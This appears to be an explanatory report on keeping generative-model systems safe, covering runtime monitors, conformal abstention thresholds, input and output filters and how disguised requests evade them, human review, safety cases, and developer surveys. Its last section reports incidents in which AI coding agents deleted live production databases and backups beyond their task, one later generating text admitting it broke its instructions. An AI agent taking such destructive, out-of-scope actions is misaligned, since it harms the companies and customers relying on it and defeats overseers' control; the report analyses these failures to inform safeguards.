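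More complicated machines often have no such formula. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from each predicted state and check that the machine ends up somewhere safe, but longer simulations are more sensitive to small errors. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers also have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

The assumption about sensors is harder to satisfy when a learned model interprets the camera images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perception component that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene. A monitor that relies on this description can work correctly and still let the vehicle hit the pedestrian. Adding a second copy of the same component helps little because both copies tend to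 make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. For example, a robot could use a laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the nearest object without recognising it.

A bad sensor reading can also make the fallback dangerous. Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its navigation sensors failed. Its designers prevent this by blocking the automatic manoeuvre when a subsystem it depends on has failed, but the pilot then has no protection from Auto GCAS against a crash.

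Stopping is often a good fallback for a robot on the ground, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight and may have to circle instead. Even on the ground, a robot that cuts power to its arm might drop a heavy box. Engineers normally verify the fallback in advance for every state in which it could take over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this with checks at runtime. Before carrying out an action, the system checks that it has a complete backup plan leading from the resulting state to safety. If a new plan fails the check, the system continues with the last one that passed. Even a neural network can then supply the backup plans, because the system never uses an unchecked plan.

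Too many interventions can also make a system less safe. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single unnecessary manoeuvre by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

A system that answers questions can decline to answer and pass the question to a person, but it needs a confidence threshold for deciding when to do so. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) sets this threshold with conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to give a stated error rate.

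Suppose the help desk wants to answer customers' questions automatically and has 199 past questions with known correct answers. For each one, the model generates ten answers, and the system's confidence is the number of the other nine that agree with the most typical answer. The system answers only if this number reaches the threshold. Let W be the number of past questions that it would answer wrongly at a given threshold, n the number of past questions, and α the error rate the company will accept. The company chooses the lowest threshold for which

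(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 199 and α = 5%, W can be at most 9, so the company raises the threshold until the system gives wrong answers to no more than nine of the past questions.

The formula adds 1 because the next question might also get a wrong answer. If the next question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 200. At most ten of these get a wrong answer, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most 10/200, or 5%. With fewer than 19 examples, even W = 0 would give more than 5%, so the system could never answer.

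The guarantee limits wrong answers to 5% of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers 40% of questions, up to 12.5% of its answers can be wrong. The 5% limit is also an average over many possible sets of examples, so a company with an unlucky set may get more errors. The method also can't detect errors that the model makes consistently, because the system's confidence is highest when all ten answers agree, even if they all contain the same wrong refund period.

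Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users need to know how often the answers they receive are correct. This rate is calculated in the same way as the rate for candidates that pass a verifier. Even with the best version of their method, only 75% of the answers given were correct, on average across six datasets.

### Why the guarantee fails when conditions change

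The calculation depends on new questions resembling the labelled examples. Suppose the system gets 2% of easy questions and 18% of hard questions wrong. If it answers equal numbers of each, its error rate is 10%. If a product recall raises the share of hard questions it answers to 70%, the error rate rises to 13.2%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes in the mix of questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the permitted level in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds for different groups of questions, two models stayed within the permitted level in every trial on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

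The model's scores can also change while the questions stay the same. Instead of abstaining, conformal prediction often returns a set of possible answers, such as every ticket label with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose the correct label is "normal" and the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.6, "normal" 0.3 and "low" 0.1. The set then contains "urgent" and "normal". If a developer lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.196 and 0.02, and the correct label drops out of the set.

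In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this effect in eight small models by varying the temperature and the quantization (the number of digits used to store each parameter). On multiple-choice questions with a target of 90%, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to choose the threshold. With other settings, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%. A provider that quietly changes how it stores a model could therefore invalidate a customer's guarantee.

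Smaller changes can do much less harm. In a test reported in *COFT* (2026), the share fell from 91% to 88% when the prompts' style changed and to 87% when their topics changed. The paper also gives a lower limit for this share of 1 − ρα, where ρ is the largest factor by which any kind of input has become more common. With ρ = 1.4 and α = 0.1, the limit is 86%. But a company would have to estimate ρ, and nobody can know in advance how much more common a new kind of complaint will become.

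One remedy is to give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs, as *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes. Another, which Doula and Mühlhäuser tried, is to set a threshold cautious enough to work in every setting they tested, though this makes the sets larger. If a company has no examples for the new conditions, it should stop relying on the stated rate and send more questions to people.

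### Input and output filters

Many services also use an input filter, which blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, and an output filter, which checks the model's answer before the user receives it. A filter can be a list of patterns or another model trained to recognise harmful text.

Even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Let r be the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

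rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 blocked requests, or 8.7%, are harmful. Blocking every harmful request would raise this share only to 9.1%, while blocking just 0.1% of harmless requests would raise it to 49%.

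A typical test hides this problem because harmful requests make up a much larger share of the test than of real traffic. If a test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99% of the requests the same filter blocked would be harmful.

*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports error rates for a filter tested by its own developers. The filter missed 6 of 369 violations (1.63%) and blocked 1 of 238 harmless requests (0.42%). A model without special training for the task missed 15.45% and blocked 35.71%. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, about 19% of blocked requests would be harmful at the filter's measured rates. But one false alarm is too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. It could be as high as 2.3%, in which case only about 4% of blocked requests would be harmful.

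Other filters differ widely in how they balance missing harmful prompts against flagging harmless ones. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025), Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts but also flagged 43% of 520 harmless ones. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and also found large differences in this balance. People can evade filters by disguising a request, so a detection rate measured on undisguised requests probably overstates how often a filter would catch a determined attacker.

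Using several filters helps less if they fail together. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, derives a limit for this. Let γ be the probability of a shared problem that could make every filter fail, such as a gap in training data they all used. If their errors are otherwise independent, and filter i misses a share eᵢ of harmful requests, the probability that all of them miss one is at most

γ + (1 − γ) × e₁ × e₂ × …

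Two filters that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent. With γ = 2%, the limit is 2.2%, and adding more filters cannot bring it below 2%. Each extra filter can also add false alarms.

A false alarm does less harm if the system responds mildly. Eslamimehr proposes a range of responses, including a limited but safe answer, a refusal that directs the user elsewhere, and internal review. A help desk could answer only the harmless part of a suspicious message.

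### Human approval

A person can catch errors that filters and thresholds miss, especially if the person has information the model lacks. For example, a clerk may remember that a customer has already received a refund. The clerk also needs enough time to check, access to the original documents, and the authority to refuse.

Time often limits human approval. A person who spends two minutes on each of the 1,094 blocked requests needs about 36 hours to review them all, and more than nine in ten turn out to be harmless. In a fast-moving machine, there may be no time for approval at all, as with the F-16 pilot who didn't respond to his instructor's calls.

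Experiments in medicine show that even experts often accept plausible wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

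Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the experts rely more heavily on wrong advice. The evidence about time pressure is weak because the study was small.

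A company can measure how well its own reviewers do by mixing known errors into their work. If 2% of proposed refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, 0.8% of all proposed refunds are still paid in error. Reviewers can do better if the system gives them the reason for an alert. Zheng and colleagues recommend telling operators which assumption failed, what became more uncertain and whether the fallback has taken over.

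### Safety cases for a model that changes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the system includes a generative model, the safety case has to explain how the other parts keep the system safe when the model is wrong. If the model can be updated, the safety case also has to identify which evidence depends on the model.

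| Evidence | After a model update |
|---|---|
| Braking tests and proof that the fallback works | Still valid if the robot, its sensors and its surroundings are the same |
| Threshold for abstaining | The company has to set it again with the new model's answers |
| Error rates of an input filter | Still valid while the requests and the filter stay the same |
| Error rates of an output filter | The company has to measure them again, because the new model makes different mistakes |
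| Share of errors that reviewers catch | The company has to measure it again, because the new model's errors may look more plausible |

Even the braking evidence may become invalid if the updated model also interprets the camera images that the monitor uses. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose a continuous safety case that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so engineers have to repeat only the affected parts after an update. Data from the running system can also show that an assumption no longer holds.

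Retesting the whole system after each update is impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Hobbs and colleagues give commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system meets this threshold would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or over 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. The evidence from verifying a small fallback can remain valid from one update to the next.

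The company also has to control which version is running and be able to undo an update. Eslamimehr proposes a signed record for each release that lists its tests, unresolved problems, risk limits, monitoring, approval and expiry date, along with a plan for returning to an earlier version. The regression tests described earlier can supply part of this evidence. But a company can't restore a model that an outside provider has withdrawn, so it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on that provider.

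### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Ticket sorting at a help desk would not normally be high-risk. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

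*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postpones these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes future changes to the software, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Canadian and British regulators joined the agency in publishing principles for such plans in 2023. The approach works for a planned change, such as retraining a model on images from a new scanner, but a manufacturer could hardly plan for an unannounced update by an outside provider.

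UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires the developer to write a safety case covering a list of topics and to keep it up to date, but it doesn't prescribe a particular design.

### Can open-ended language have a safe region?

Zheng and colleagues write that for many open-ended tasks, safety is "difficult even to specify". A robot's safe region depends on distances and speeds that sensors can measure, and engineers can use physics to predict what will happen next, but nobody has an equation for what a reader will do with an answer. The same sentence about a drug dose can help a nurse and endanger a patient who misunderstands it. A system that responds in language also has no fallback that is safe in every situation, since declining to answer could be the most dangerous response to somebody who describes the symptoms of a heart attack.

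A safe region is useful because it lets a system restrict what an agent does without having to define every harmful sentence. For the help desk, the region could include limits of €50 per refund and €200 per customer each month. Without the monthly limit, an agent could pay a customer ten refunds of €49, each acceptable on its own. Ordinary code can check both limits before each refund and send any that exceeds either one to a person. The safe region is then exact, and a model update doesn't change it.

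Some designs try to extend the idea to the meaning of what a model proposes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is safe remains probabilistic. Eslamimehr's system allows only responses whose estimated risk is below a fixed limit, unless none qualifies, in which case it chooses the one with the lowest estimate. Because the estimates come from imperfect detectors, a dangerous response still gets through if its estimated risk is low.

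The two sides disagree more about what a system says than about what it does. A company can guarantee that its help-desk agent never pays a customer more than €200 a month without a person's approval, but not that the agent will never wrongly tell a customer that a warranty has expired. If the warranty date is in a database, code can check that claim, and the company can extend the safe region to include it. For advice that code can't check, the company has to rely on measured error rates, which hold only while the model and the questions stay similar.

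## What do systems in use show?

Most of the error rates given so far come from benchmarks and experiments, which have known right answers. A company that runs a model on real customers' requests usually doesn't know the right answers, and if it does measure its errors, it rarely publishes the results. Outsiders have to infer how these systems perform from surveys of developers, software logs, reviews of published deployments and reports of individual accidents.

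### What developers report

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025 to learn how developers build and test agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Their main survey results use only the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot with real users.

| Finding | Share | Number of answers | 95% confidence interval |
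|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses | 56% to 79% |
| The team uses an off-the-shelf model without further training | 70% | 20 interviews | 48% to 85% |
| People evaluate the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey responses | 57% to 86% |
| The agent may take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 survey responses | 53% to 77% |

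The number of answers varies because every survey question was optional, and the figure for off-the-shelf models comes from the interviews. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the number of answers as if the respondents were a random sample of developers. They weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Forty-seven percent of the agents took fewer than five steps before a person intervened. Short runs limit how far errors can build up. The interviewed teams also limited steps because the agents planned unpredictably and long runs were slow. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the order of the work in advance. An insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each part, but it can't skip any. Only one team let its agent explore freely,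 in a sandbox.

Pan and colleagues found that agents took more steps on their own in a sample that included prototypes and research systems than in one limited to production systems. They interpret this as developers reducing autonomy on the way to production. But the survey compared different systems at one time and didn't follow any through development, so the difference may also arise because agents that take few steps are more likely to reach production.

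Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models from outside providers. Several avoided further training because they would have to repeat it whenever they switched to a new version. Even without further training, a new version can break an agent whose instructions and tests were written for the old one, so some teams run both versions side by side.

The 74% for human evaluation covers both testing during development and approval of outputs in production. Respondents could name several methods, and 52% used a model as a judge, while 42% used fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that used a judge combined it with human review. Pan and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an expert checks answers with low confidence scores and a random share of those with high scores. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring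 and comparisons between two versions in use. Such comparisons can show that one version does better than the other, but not how often either is wrong.

Many agents can be slow because they work in the background. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could run this way, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. A nurse who would otherwise spend an hour on an insurance form doesn't mind waiting five minutes for a draft. The extra time lets a system generate several candidates or give a judge model longer to reason. The five agents that had to respond immediately, including those that talked to customers by voice, had much less time for this.

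Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main challenge in developing agents. Their survey is limited evidence for this, because 11 of 29 respondents (38%) ranked "core technical performance" first, a category that also includes scalability, response time and limits on computing power. The interviews support the conclusion more directly. Seven teams lacked adequate tests and had to rely on expert review, and five found that mistakes increased as tasks became more complex.

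### Who answered, and when

The survey reached people through events about agents, an online course and professional networks. Some of the interviewed teams came from the researchers' own contacts, and teams needed their companies' permission to take part. A team whose agent has just lost customer data is less likely to volunteer. The main results also exclude agents that companies abandoned before a pilot.

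Suppose half of all deployed agents take at most ten steps, and their developers are twice as likely as other developers to answer the survey. Then 67% of the agents in the survey would take at most ten steps, almost exactly the share Pan and colleagues found. Nobody knows the real response rates, so this example shows only that self-selection could produce such a result. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

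The interviewed teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 as the leading models they used. Newer models can complete much longer software tasks, so some teams have probably raised their step limits since the interviews. Other limits have little to do with the model's ability. For example, a company may still want a person to approve a payment however good the model is. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how developers approach their work and warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates.

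Companies also change models more slowly than providers release them. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported in *State of AI Engineering* (2026) that GPT-4o was still the most common model in its customers' recorded requests in March 2026. By then, OpenAI had removed it from the ChatGPT interface. A 2025 survey may therefore describe many current systems better than its date suggests, although it can't describe the newest ones.

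### What the logs record

Datadog used records of model calls from more than a thousand customers. For each call, its software can record which model was used, roughly how much text the call contained and whether it returned an error code.

In February 2026, 5% of calls returned an error. Rate limits caused 60% of these errors, meaning that a customer had sent more requests than the provider allowed or had capacity for. In March, 2% of calls returned an error, and rate limits caused nearly 8.4 million of those errors, almost a third. The other errors included temporary server faults and requests that the provider rejected for other reasons.

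Multiplying these figures shows that rate limits stopped about 3% of all calls in February and about 0.6% in March. All other errors fell much less, from about 2% to 1.4%. So most of the improvement came from fewer rate-limit errors, and an estimate based on one month could be badly wrong for the next.

Even a 2% failure rate can disrupt a long task. If failures were independent, an agent making 20 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one failed call at the March rate and a 64% chance at the February rate. But rate limits tend to stop many calls at once during a burst of traffic, so fewer tasks run into them, but those that do may lose several calls in a row. The program can usually wait and try again, but if hundreds of agents retry immediately, they add to the traffic and cause more failures. Datadog recommends queues, pauses between attempts and a maximum number of calls per task.

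A successful call can still return a wrong answer. If a help desk's model labels a report of a payment outage "low", the provider returns the label without an error code, and the log records a success. Conversely, a call that fails and then succeeds on a second attempt counts as an error, even though the customer never notices. The 2% is therefore not an estimate of the share of wrong answers, which could be much higher or lower.

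Datadog sells the monitoring tools that its report recommends, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise problems that monitoring can find. It acknowledges that its customers use cloud services more and take software performance more seriously than companies in general. The counts of error codes are probably reliable for those customers, but a small company without monitoring may have a different failure rate.

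Datadog's records support the finding that most deployed agents are simple. Of the requests to agentic applications, 59% made only one service call and 18% made three or more. A service call isn't the same as a step in the survey, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Networks, scheduling and chip design

Mistakes in computing infrastructure can affect thousands of users at once, so engineers give models less control there. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 275 papers on using generative and other learned models in software, computer hardware and chip design.

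In computer networks, a language model can turn an operator's request, such as one to reroute video traffic, into settings for the equipment. Deployed systems typically test these settings in a simulation before applying them to the real network. Many also keep conventional control mechanisms to enforce safety limits while the network runs.

Scheduling software decides which computer runs which job and when. Production systems still mostly use rules that engineers designed, such as backfilling, which runs small jobs in the gaps while a large one waits for enough free machines. Learned models mainly supply estimates, such as how long a job will take, and language models suggest settings or help operators find problems. A wrong estimate can waste time, but the scheduler still applies its own rules.

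Chip designers divide the work in the same way, but they use models at build time, while they are designing the chip. Assistants from Cadence and Synopsys, two makers of chip design software, can write candidate tests and assertions (formal statements of what a circuit must always do). Existing simulators and proof tools run them, and an engineer decides whether to keep them.

The main exception is the placement of components on a chip, where several companies have used learned systems in production. Google's system reduced the planning time for parts of its AI processors from weeks to hours. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good results, so it isn't a clear example of a generative model. Other researchers have questioned whether the results can be reproduced, because early versions depended on Google's private tools.

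Google also uses a learned model at runtime to manage computer memory. The model predicts how long each piece of data will be needed, and the system stores long-lived data together. This model is also predictive rather than generative, so the review has few examples of generative models directly controlling infrastructure while it runs.

Tschand and colleagues conclude that companies adopt these models when they have tools to verify the results, and that a more capable model alone isn't enough. That is plausible, but a review of papers can't fully test it, because fields with good simulators usually also have clear goals and plenty of data, which make models easier to use too. The review also describes designs that explicitly separate generation from checking as "largely confined to research prototypes". Companies probably get most of the benefit by running a model's suggestions through checking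 tools they already had.

### Three documented failures

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduction after travelling. The airline's staff later told him he couldn't. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him $650.88 in damages.

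The law firm Lerners points out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The system lacked a check that the answer agreed with that page. The airline could also have displayed the policy's wording whenever somebody asked about these fares. It isn't clear that the chatbot used a generative model. WeirFoulds' *Commercial Litigation Insights* notes that the tribunal described it as an "automated system", and the conversation took place before most companies had deployed language models. But a customer who relies on a wrong answer suffers the same loss whichever technology produced it.

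*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports the second failure, in which Claude Opus 5, working as a coding agent, mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov blames the unlimited permissions that the developer had given the agent. If the agent's login had worked only for the test copy, the same mistake would have left the live database intact.

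In the third case, also from 2026, an agent reached systems outside its task. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent's task concerned only a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes.

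Rental companies lost reservations and new customer registrations, and some couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect cars. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the disruption lasted for hours and that the company couldn't fully recover several months of data. Several safeguards were missing:

- The agent had access to a credential with much broader permissions than its purpose required.
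- The cloud service didn't ask anyone to confirm the deletion.
- The backups were in the same storage volume as the database, so the deletion removed both.

Backups kept elsewhere would have limited the damage even if the other two safeguards had failed.

These details come mainly from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who also said he had contacted lawyers. The agent later generated text saying that it had guessed and broken its instructions. That text is another output of the same model, so it isn't reliable evidence of what caused the deletion. But the deletion does show that written instructions didn't stop the agent. Techzine draws the same conclusion about safety rules in prompts. This matters for the agents in the survey too, because some of the interviewed teams restrict their agents partly through prompts.

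### Where the evidence agrees

The survey and the review both find that developers limit what a model can do without a check. In the interviews, six teams gave their agents read-only access to data, and three ran them in sandboxes or simulated environments. Network operators test a model's configurations before using them. In the two database failures, such a limit was missing or too weak, and the model's mistake took effect immediately.

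We can't infer from this how much such limits reduce failures. If a restricted agent tries to delete a database and the system blocks it, the company may record the attempt but has little reason to tell a journalist. News reports therefore cover many cases in which safeguards were missing and few in which they worked. Companies may also hide embarrassing failures, and reporters prefer dramatic ones. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a dramatic failure, but reporters may never cover an agent that slightly miscalculates a thousand invoices.

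The sources disagree about the main problem. Developers in the interviews mostly worried about wrong results and the difficulty of checking them, while Datadog emphasises rate limits. Both can be right, because a log of error codes doesn't show whether an answer was correct, and developers may regard a rate limit as routine if their program just tries again.

### Why there is no failure rate per use

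Incident reports can't give a failure rate per use because they describe a few failures without the total number of uses. Three deleted databases could mean three failures in 10,000 agent sessions or in 100 million. Datadog has both numbers for calls that return errors, but not for wrong answers. Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a given time, but they asked about designs and methods and don't report that probability for any system. The review by Tschand and colleagues can't give a common rate either, because the studies it collects use different tasks and measures.

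Even with complete records, the failure rate would depend on what counts as a failure. Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 requests, each with one model call. The provider returns an error for 200 calls, and retries fix most of them. The agent gives 300 wrong answers, of which reviewers catch 240. The other 60 reach customers, and two cause a financial loss. The failure rate is 2% for calls, 3% for answers before review, 0.6% for answers that reach customers and 0.02% for losses. Software like Datadog's would count the failed calls, and a newspaper might report one of the two losses.

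A company can estimate how often its system gives wrong answers by having people check a random sample, as some of the interviewed teams do for answers with high confidence scores. If reviewers check 500 answers and find ten wrong, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. This assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 60% of errors, the estimate should be about 3.3%.

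Sampling works much less well for rare, destructive actions. If an agent deletes important data once in 10,000 sessions, a random sample of 500 sessions has only a 5% chance of including a deletion. As with aircraft, testing alone is a poor way to show that failures are this rare. The company would need about 30,000 sessions without a deletion, because an agent that failed at this rate would average about three deletions in that many.
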